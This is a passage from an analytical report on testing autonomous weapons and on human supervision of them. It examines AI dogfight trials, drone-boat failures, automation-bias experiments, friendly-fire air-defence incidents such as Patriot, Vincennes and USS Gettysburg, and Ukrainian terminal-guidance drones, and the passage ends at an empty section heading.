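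The team increased the difficulty in stages, starting the software on defensive manoeuvres, then moving to offensive ones and finally nose-to-nose passes. Defense One (2024) reported that two pilots stayed aboard for safety. They could switch the software off but did not need to during the dogfights, according to The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight*. This is meaningful because dangerous flying would have given them reason to intervene.

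The public record does not show how well the software fought. Officials told Breaking Defense that it had performed well but withheld its win-loss ratio for national security reasons. The programme's manager told reporters that the purpose of the trial was to find a way of testing such software safely, and the trial achieved that.

The 21 flights also did not all test the same software. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes engineers reprogramming it almost daily, and DefenseScoop put the total at more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical code. This is a sensible way to develop software, but it means the early flights are only weak evidence about the version that flew in September.

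Combat tests with the X-62A continued in 2024, according to DARPA. On 2 May, the Secretary of the Air Force rode in the cockpit while the software flew the aircraft. Johns Hopkins APL, which had built the simulator, reported that the team had been running tests since April to prepare for the flight. The flight showed that officials were confident the software was safe, but it added little evidence about combat.

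### Combat aircraft with nobody aboard

The US Air Force wants drones to fly alongside its crewed fighters. Two prototypes made their first flights in 2025, General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August and Anduril's YFQ-44A in October. In February 2026 the Air Force reported that both had flown with mission software from other companies, which showed that it could change the software without rebuilding the aircraft. Early flights like these mostly test whether an aircraft takes off, follows commands and lands. There is no safety pilot on board, so engineers have to rely on a data link, programmed limits and empty airspace.

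In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let software from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter on three flights with a pilot aboard. The software manoeuvred the aircraft for long-range missile shots and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the last flight the opponent was a real Gripen. The flights were a harder test of perception than AlphaDogfight because long-range combat depends more on sensor data than a gun fight does, but three flights are too few to estimate how often the software fails.

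Two uncrewed aircraft shot down target drones with missiles in late 2025. Turkey's Kizilelma hit a jet-powered drone over the Black Sea in November, and an MQ-28, which Boeing builds in Australia, destroyed its target in December. In the MQ-28 test, according to Boeing, a crewed fighter found the target and shared its position, an operator aboard a radar aircraft authorised the shot, and the MQ-28 moved into position and fired.

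Each of these trials was a single interception on a range where the organisers knew which aircraft was the target. They show that the aircraft, missile and data links can work together. The Australian test does not show whether the drone could have picked out an enemy among airliners, because people and other aircraft did that part of the task.

### Driving off road

A vehicle on open ground has less structure to rely on than an aircraft. It has no lanes to follow, and a harmless bush may have the same shape as a rock that would break an axle. DARPA set up its RACER programme to make uncrewed vehicles drive across such terrain as fast as a human driver would.

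In its first experiment, at Fort Irwin in the Californian desert in early 2022, three teams made more than 40 autonomous runs of about 2 miles each, reaching just under 20 miles per hour. DARPA said the main difficulty at higher speeds was rocks, bushes and ditches of various sizes. In Texas in late 2023, two teams ran vehicles with nobody aboard over terrain with trees, thick vegetation, slopes and water crossings. They completed more than 30 runs of 3 to 10 miles, totaling about 150 miles, at up to 30 miles per hour.

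This was clear progress, because the runs became longer and faster, covered more varied terrain, and no longer had a safety driver. But top speed is a poor guide to average speed, and DARPA's public summaries did not break down human interventions by terrain. A vehicle that needed help once in 50 miles on dry grass and once a mile in scrub would be useful on the grass but a burden in the scrub, and a combined total would not show the difference.

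Dust and vegetation slow a vehicle mainly by shortening the distance it can see. Suppose a vehicle takes half a second to react to an obstacle and can brake on loose soil at 4 metres per second squared. At speed v, in metres per second, it needs a distance of

0.5v + v²/8

metres to stop. At 30 miles per hour, or 13.4 metres per second, that is about 29 metres. If dust cuts its view to 15 metres, it has to slow to about 20 miles per hour. It also has to decide whether the dust is itself an obstacle, since a laser scanner receives echoes from both. Tall grass presents a similar problem, because a scanner may register it as a wall or fail to detect the ditch behind it.

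None of these runs included an enemy, who could dig a ditch, lay a mine or drive ahead to raise dust.

### The Navy's drone boats in 2025

Some of the clearest public failures happened on the open sea, the most structured of these settings. In July 2025, the US Navy was testing several drone boats together off California when one built by Saronic stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a boat built by BlackSea Technologies hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters, which obtained video. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the BlackSea boat approaching at high speed, hitting a wave and riding up.

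A stationary boat in clear view is a simpler obstacle than a fishing fleet at night. The accident also shows that a machine that stops can endanger another nearby. Engineers who had tested each boat alone could have missed this hazard.

Reuters reported that in a separate test a few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized a support boat, throwing its captain into the water. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) attributes the accidents to software problems, communication failures between the boats' own systems and outside software, and human error. The people running a trial can therefore contribute to accidents as well as help prevent them.

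The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril's software had shut down during another exercise off California in May, and that sailors had warned afterwards of a risk to life. Anduril replied that failures were a normal part of development. That is partly right, because a programme with no failures is probably avoiding difficult tests. But the reply would be more convincing if the company or the Navy had published how many runs each version of the software completed.

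The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies crashes of Anduril's flying drones as malfunctions of AI systems. The classification relies on press reports, so it is weak evidence of whether faulty autonomy, a mechanical fault or an operator caused a particular crash.

It is hard to tell what has been fixed since. After the July collision, the Pentagon paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software, according to Reuters. Neither the Navy nor the manufacturers appear to have published a repeat of the same tests with the same number of boats, which would be the best evidence that the faults are gone.

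A simpler task at sea produced a better result the same summer. On 30 June 2025, engineers from NIWC Atlantic, a Navy technical centre, tracked a small drone boat called Lightfish as it left South Carolina to cross the Atlantic. The aim was to show that staff could keep command of a boat across an ocean and from one military region to another. The route had weeks of weather but few objects to avoid and no other drone boats to coordinate with, so the crossing was a good test of endurance and communications but not of collision avoidance.

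### What demonstrations leave out

A demonstration proves that a machine can do something at least once in the conditions the organisers arranged. It can be valuable even without an enemy. The X-62A flights, for example, removed doubt about whether machine-learning software could fly a full-sized fighter near another aircraft without the safety pilots having to take over.

Trials narrow the range of likely failure rates only for the conditions they sample, so trials without enemy interference provide little evidence about contested use. If a drone has made all its runs with a working data link, more runs of the same kind will not show how often it succeeds when an enemy jams the link.

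Directive 3000.09 requires tests against adaptive adversaries. To make such tests convincing, testers would also have to freeze the software for the whole series, decide in advance what counts as an intervention, and report every run, at least to independent reviewers. The trials with the fullest public results are still mostly the most structured ones.

### Whether people accept bad advice from a machine

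Safety pilots are unusually capable supervisors because they know the aircraft, watch only one machine and expect trouble. Researchers have studied less favourable cases, mostly by giving people advice from a machine and recording whether they follow it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their answer.

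People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice in 20 per cent of cases. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People seem to become more trusting of AI with a little familiarity, then more cautious as they gain more. The rates measure reliance rather than error, since the advice was often correct. Many participants also had good reason to want help, as they had scored only 53 per cent in practice, barely better than guessing.

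**Cadets and civilians.** Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured advice-taking only in the easier rounds, in which a person could check the answer against a guide.

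| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Classed as rejecting correct AI advice, share of rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most relevant to a supervisor because it counts only rounds in which the machine was wrong. The 95 per cent intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. But the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the study cannot separate the effect of military training from differences in the kind of person who enters West Point.

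The last row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they analysed only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 524 easy rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed. If so, a cadet who was already right and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The study is therefore better evidence that cadets resist wrong advice than that they ignore good advice.

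Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested "under these conditions", and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-judged trust, which is fair if the description is accurate. In the experiment, though, the description did not predict whether the advice was right. A supervisor who relies on a weapon's good test record may likewise trust it too much when a unit uses it outside its tested envelope.

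**Israeli personnel and strike decisions.** *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest of the military studies, used a close replica of a real decision-support system for targeting in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion (a reluctance to rely on a machine's advice), especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

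Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

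The result is evidence against the common claim that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends, but it does not show that they can tell good recommendations from bad ones. An officer who rejected at random one in five of the targets the software recommended would appear averse to it and still approve 80 per cent of its mistakes. More detail could raise trust in wrong recommendations as easily as in right ones. People who know that researchers are watching and that nobody will die may also take more care than a tired targeting cell with hundreds of names to process.

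*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, found no clear sign that labels from recognition software make decisions about whether to shoot better or worse. In 2024, the researchers showed 81 Australian trainee officers 12 video clips each. In each clip, a stranger carrying a weapon or a harmless object such as a phone approached friendly troops, and the trainee decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels that imitated the software's, and some of those labels were wrong.

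Correct labels did not significantly improve the trainees' decisions, and wrong ones did not significantly worsen them. In some clips, the object the stranger was carrying affected decisions far more than the label did. However, the researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and the trainees could usually see the object. With 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

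### When a supervisor cannot check

People deferred much more in other experiments. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports that random advice from an AI reduced people's accuracy by about 20 per cent in two simulations of decisions to kill. People were less confident when their first answer was wrong, and more likely to change it. They were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian than one that someone was an enemy, which gives bystanders some protection.

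There is also evidence against the idea that high stakes make people resist a machine. *Raising the Stakes* (2025), a civilian experiment, measured how often people who were right at first kept their answer when the AI was wrong. They tended to do so less often when the stakes were higher. The effect was medium-sized but only a trend, so it gives reason to doubt the Israeli finding but does not refute it.

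A plausible explanation for the differences between these results is that people rely on a machine when they cannot judge for themselves. The Australian trainees could see a rifle, and the cadets could compare a wing with a drawing. The supervisor of a drone 40 kilometres away may have only the drone's camera and the label its software has attached. In fog, or among unfamiliar ships, the supervisor and the classifier are both likely to make more mistakes. People would then be most likely to accept the machine's answer when it is least reliable.

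An unreliable aid can do more harm than having none. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research indicating that an aid may lead to more errors when its reliability falls below about 70 to 75 per cent. The figure comes from a range of tasks and is only a rough guide for weapons, but it suggests that a recognition aid that helps operators inside its operating envelope could start to mislead them soon after leaving it.

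Human correction can also reduce the accuracy of a good machine. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams performing one-to-one face* describes five earlier experiments in which civilians used software to help them compare faces. Software with accuracy above 90.5 per cent improved people's performance, but the person and software together did worse than the software alone. People overturned some of the software's correct decisions and accepted some of its mistakes. A military that adds a human check therefore needs to measure how the person and machine perform together, because the check may add errors as well as remove them.

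### Noticing a departure and acting in time

Supervision works only if an operator notices a problem, judges it correctly and acts before it causes harm. Most of these experiments tested only whether operators judged correctly. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not study errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine has raised no alarm. These errors are the main concern when a weapon leaves its operating envelope without detecting it.

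*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment closer to the task of noticing, in which participants looked for undersea threats with and without software that pointed out possible targets. They used the software sensibly, but it did not improve their detection or classification at times of day when they were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms, as operators on a night shift might.

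*Don't blame me* (2026) mainly studied how responsible people felt after taking over from a drone. Participants watched ten 40-second flight videos. At a critical moment, a sound signalled that they had to take control, and the video stopped ten seconds later. They then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions, some of which were unavailable in certain conditions, or to reject them all. The last video was designed so that every action caused a crash.

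In the study, an alarm alerted the supervisor to the problem, the scene froze, and a menu listed the possible responses. An operator whose drone has mistaken a ferry for a warship may get none of these. Participants had 17 seconds from the alarm to the deadline, in which time a drone diving at 50 metres per second would cover 850 metres.

Even expert supervisors can have too little time to intervene. The European reported that in the X-62A's nose-to-nose passes, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, the safety pilots would have had 1.1 seconds at the closest point to avert a collision had the aircraft been on course for one. They could protect themselves only by watching for trouble well before that point and relying on limits set in advance.

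The success rates at each step of supervision multiply. Suppose an operator notices 80 per cent of dangerous departures, judges 90 per cent of those correctly, and acts in time on 80 per cent of the ones judged correctly. Supervision then prevents 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 58 per cent, of the accidents. Even if better training in how to weigh a machine's advice raised the middle figure to 100 per cent, supervision would prevent only 64 per cent.

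No experiment described here measures all these steps together in military operators. Such an experiment would give operators long shifts, several machines to watch and a rare departure from the envelope that triggers no alarm. Without such results, militaries have little basis for allowing wider limits on time, area or targets on the grounds that an operator can intervene.

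## What investigations of air-defence accidents found

Armed forces have used automated air defences in combat for decades, longer than any other weapons with autonomous modes. When an air-defence system destroys a friendly or civilian aircraft, investigators can often reconstruct the event from recorded data and testimony. Their reports cover whether the crew noticed a problem, how they judged it and whether they acted in time, while experiments on supervisors have mostly tested these steps separately. In the best-documented cases, the equipment had faults or limits, but much of the trouble came from environments for which the system or its crew was poorly prepared.

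### The British Tornado

Patriot is an American ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The missile struck at about 17,900 feet, just after the aircraft had begun its descent, and killed the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

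The sequence began when Patriot's computer classified a Tornado descending towards its base as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to its identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

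The next safeguard was identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The battery could send the encrypted query, known as Mode 4, but the Tornado did not answer. Its IFF had probably lost power, and some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for aircraft without working IFF, but the crew did not know they needed them.

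Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, Mode 1, which nobody had loaded into the battery's equipment. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. If the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, though, the missing codes would have made no difference.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The British report calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked without a direct link to headquarters, not that the machine chose its own targets.

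The soldiers saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. They fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but a real missile could have killed them in that time.

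The crew had followed its rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's settings, rules, training, communications or IFF procedures. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The board's broader explanation is more convincing, because transponder failure is foreseeable and the battery had little else to protect a friendly aircraft when it happened.

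Britain responded mainly by changing its own procedures and equipment. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. By May 2004 the ministry was implementing the recommendations. But US forces controlled the classification criteria, so the board could only ask British liaison officers to follow up on what those forces did.

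### The US Navy F/A-18

On 2 April, less than two weeks after the Tornado accident, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White had named avoiding Patriot missiles as a top concern in his last e-mail home. More than 1,000 aircraft were flying over Iraq every day, along "airborne highways" that the military had created to keep them apart.

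Two Patriot batteries had mistaken White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The second battery's agreement was probably weaker confirmation than it seemed, because both batteries used the same type of equipment and could make the same mistake. The investigation also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not include which procedures they violated or why the batteries misidentified the aircraft.

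Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command took more than 20 months to release the report and decided against disciplinary action. Before the release, Riggs (2004) had asked in *Blue On Blue* whether chronic problems with the newly upgraded Patriot contributed to the accident. The public summary lacks the detail to answer that question or to establish whether White would have survived if the soldiers had followed procedure. The Tornado's crew died even though the soldiers who fired had followed their rules, so following the rules was not a reliable safeguard on its own.

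### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's whole record in the war. Patriot was a substantial success as a missile defence. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

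The same 30 days included some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic". The board considered such a design necessary under heavy missile attack, when there are many real targets and little time, but nearly everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly.

The two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 flights. By the board's account, Patriot crews fired at nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the objects they engaged were friendly. That share was high because friendly flights far outnumbered hostile missiles, just as most alarms are false on a fishing ground with few hostile vessels. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the board estimated that there had been millions of opportunities for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft, enough for even a very rare fault to kill someone.

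The board identified two other weaknesses:

- Mode 4 identification "performed very poorly". Training exercises had already revealed this many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Air-defence systems did not share data as commanders tended to assume. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", and in some cases even its link to its own battalion was weak.

A US aircraft also fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site, so the confusion ran in both directions.

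The mismatch extended to how the army moved. A report quoted by the Arms Control Association contrasted the offensive campaign in Iraq with the Cold War task of defending Europe and called for Patriot units that could keep moving with advancing troops. A battery that has just moved or is waiting for its radios is more likely than a settled one to lack an adequate air picture.

The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. SpaceNews summarised the findings as showing that Patriot had too much autonomy. That is a reasonable description of the operating protocol, but in the Tornado case the soldiers did decide to fire. Requiring a person to approve each shot would have changed little unless that person also had better information and training that encouraged doubt.

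More human control also carries a risk, because operators who check every track carefully could be overwhelmed by a large missile attack. The board expected future wars to be harder, with Patriot defending against aircraft and missiles at once. A sensible protocol would therefore use tight criteria and deliberate human checks when friendly traffic is heavy, and faster automatic responses during a mass attack. However, it is difficult to recognise in time which of these situations a battery is in.

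### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. Its crew had acted against largely correct data. The Patriot crew made nearly the opposite mistake fifteen years later, when it accepted a wrong classification from its computer.

Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and weapons. The captain turned the key that allowed the missiles to launch. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with tapes that recorded the ship's radar data and the buttons operators pressed.

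When the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft, Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One of its guns had failed, and the ship turned violently at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. In the control room, equipment fell and the display lights flickered. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas.

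The first error concerned IFF. An operator selected the airliner on a display, but the IFF equipment kept receiving replies from the area around the airport because its range setting did not follow the aircraft automatically. It picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal travelled unusually far in that day's atmospheric conditions. The operator announced an F-14, and although one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, nobody else in the control room disputed the label.

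The captain received correct altitudes until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then an operator began to report that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. After the shootdown, the ship sent a report that differed sharply from its own tapes:

| | Ship's report afterwards | Tapes just before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | Above 12,000 feet, climbing |
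| Speed | 445 knots | About 385 knots |
| IFF | Military code | Civilian code only |

One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, but had apparently seen the altitude of the falling wreck, 33 seconds after the missile struck. But several people had reported or heard of a descent before the launch, so false memory does not explain everything. A psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort what they see to fit that expectation. The investigators also thought the operator might have confused the figures for range and altitude. They could not establish which explanation was right.

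The layout of the displays made the error harder to catch. The captain's large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so somebody had to read it from a small panel on a console. The officer advising the captain on air threats had such a panel in front of him but relied on reports from colleagues he trusted. The decision to fire came about 3 minutes 40 seconds after the captain first learned of the possible threat, and only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

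The head of Central Command thought the altitude report might have been pivotal, but the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive. Both considered the captain's decision justified by the information available. However, the American military was judging its own crew, and the investigators lacked evidence that Iran was best placed to provide, such as the flight recorder.

The investigators wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft "were designed primarily for the open ocean environment". In the Gulf, 18 commercial air routes crossed at least half of the navigable water, and one regional control centre handled more than 1,700 commercial flights in a week. A ship close to an airport also had little time to study an aircraft before it came within range. The chairman noted that this eroded the main advantages of Aegis, including its long-range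 radar.

The crew tried to compensate by issuing warnings, but did not make clear which aircraft the warnings were for. The airliner's pilots were busy with take-off and air traffic control, and were probably not listening to the international distress frequency. The crew took their silence as a sign of hostility, and the Patriot computer later used the lack of an IFF reply in a similar way.

The captain of the USS Sides, another warship nearby, saw the airliner at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. This is evidence that a calmer crew could reach a better conclusion, but the comparison is imperfect because Sides was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading towards it.

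The investigators believed that the captain of Vincennes might have held fire if he had relied only on the ship's data. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, as the Department of Defense acknowledged. Even without the F-14 label, the airliner would have remained an "unidentified assumed hostile" contact that was closing on the ship and not responding to warnings. An automatic rule based on those facts might have fired too, so the accident does not show that Vincennes should have fired automatically. An unintended engagement can occur even when a person makes the decision or the radar track is correct.

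The investigation recommended showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF range setting follow the selected aircraft. It also proposed clearer warnings that gave the aircraft's position, altitude and course. It suggested that some training drones imitate airliners and others imitate attackers, so that crews would practise holding fire. The defence secretary forwarded the report for action, but these documents do not show how thoroughly the Navy made each change.

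### The USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

Some of the same problems recurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first for an anti-ship cruise missile of the kind that Yemen's Houthi forces were firing at the ships. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed that aircraft, whose two crew members ejected and survived. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other F/A-18.

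The Navy published a redacted version of its investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describe the 152-page report in detail. Gettysburg's IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had also deteriorated and had been down for about three hours that evening.

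The Washington Times (2025) reported that a shift change had just brought in operators who did not know that IFF was not working. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so the returning jets appeared to them as unknown contacts. The crew had needed to reduce the cruiser's radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and coverage stayed reduced until shortly before the missiles were fired. A radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

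Each loss of information removed some of the structure the crew relied on. The open sea was still uncluttered, but the crew could no longer reasonably treat a contact without a friendly signal as probably hostile. A crew that knew about the fault could have added checks or required confirmation from the carrier before firing.

Investigators still concluded that the captain's decision was wrong given all the information available to the ship, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. They criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). Experiments on automation bias have measured a similar tendency, but in this case the operators also did not know a basic fact about their equipment.

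Although somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the officer in charge of the strike group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third F/A-18 during the incident but did not fire. The delay shows that a supervisor who can stop a weapon in principle may be too confused to do so, even after an explicit warning.

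More practice together might have helped. Gettysburg was responsible for the group's air defence but had operated with it on only 7 of the previous 45 days. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises the lack of joint training, cohesion and "forceful backup" (subordinates firmly challenging a mistake). This official summary omits the IFF and Link 16 faults, so someone who read only the summary might conclude that better training would be enough.

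Navy officials told reporters that the IFF problem was not confined to cruisers and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. A response that addresses both the equipment and the crews is more convincing than blaming the captain alone, but the Navy has not published evidence of how much these changes have reduced the risk.

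### Two weaker cases

In March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences, a term many readers would take to mean a ground-based missile system.

Later reports suggested that a piloted Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down the three F-15Es. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* noted that damage to one of the aircraft was consistent with air-to-air combat, though TWZ could not confirm the report. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* gave a similar account but said American officials had not publicly confirmed it. No final inquiry appears to be public, so the incident should not count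 as a failure of automatic air defence.

Commentators also often cite a 2007 accident in South Africa, in which an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise. The reported cause was a mechanical failure, although the gun had automated functions and early speculation centred on its computer. The accident is therefore poor evidence that software selected people as targets or misjudged its surroundings. It better supports using physical stops to limit where a gun can point, and keeping people out of its possible field of fire during an exercise.

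### Failure rates and avoided accidents

Inquiries can explain well how one accident happened, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often such accidents will happen. For example, if the two Patriot shootdowns were independent chance events, a 95 per cent interval for the underlying rate would run from about 1 in 170,000 flights to 1 in 5,700. The true uncertainty is greater, because batteries shared software and training, and many of the flights may never have come near a Patriot. The rate would also change with a different mix of aircraft, missiles and communications faults.

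Case reports leave out most occasions when a crew questioned a false alarm and held fire. The third F/A-18 that Gettysburg targeted is known only because investigators were already studying the other two. An archive of shootdowns includes only the false alarms that crews acted on, so it could look the same whether crews reject 99 for every one they act on or usually notice nothing wrong and the aircraft leaves their range before they fire.

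The accidents that automation prevents are even harder to count. Nobody can know how many people the nine Iraqi missiles would have killed if Patriot crews had reacted more slowly. In 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark by mistake. In response, American commanders received revised rules before the Vincennes incident, which emphasised that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. The rules addressed a real danger, but they also encouraged captains to decide earlier about ambiguous aircraft.

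Investigators know how the event ended, which can make warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. Militaries also redact their reports and choose what to emphasise in summaries. A useful safety record would include every friendly or civilian aircraft that a system classified as hostile, whether or not the crew fired, and the number of such aircraft it classified correctly. The Senate's proposed repository of failures and near misses would supply part of this, but investigators could not calculate a failure rate from it without a count of ordinary encounters.

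## How autonomous weapons are used in current wars

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, software usually takes control of a weapon only for the last kilometre or so of its flight, after a soldier has found and chosen the target. Weapons that search for targets themselves are rarer, and the evidence about them is weaker. The American campaign against Iran in 2026 relied on another kind of AI, decision-support software that recommended targets for people to approve.

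### A person chooses the target and software steers

The typical weapon on the Ukrainian front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. CSIS reported in mid-2026 that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. An FPV strike typically needs three to six people, including the pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack.

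A drone's weak point is its radio link. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), a study based on dozens of interviews, describes portable Russian jammers that cut the link within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even a working link may have a delay of two to three seconds, during which a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers 56 to 83 metres.

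Terminal guidance, which Ukrainian soldiers call last-mile navigation, deals with all of these problems. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video and locks on to it. Software aboard the drone then follows the target and steers towards it, with or without a link to the pilot. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a terminal guidance module, made up of a camera and a small computer, for about $50 to $100. The module uses one algorithm to track the target, another to fly the drone and a neural network to keep updating the target's outline.

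A drone that follows a target selected by its pilot is semi-autonomous in American terms. The pilot also supplies most of the structure the software needs. The software can follow a lorry without identifying it as military, or even as a lorry. It can still fail, for example if the lock slips to another vehicle driving alongside, and the pilot cannot correct the error if the link is jammed.

There is little time for circumstances to change after the pilot decides to attack. In combat, drones recognise targets from about 1 kilometre away on average, according to CSIS, and from up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. At 100 kilometres per hour, a drone covers 1 kilometre in 36 seconds. In that time, a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres per hour could go 600 metres and perhaps enter a village, but a pilot who has just looked at the road can usually foresee that.

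### What the hit rates measure

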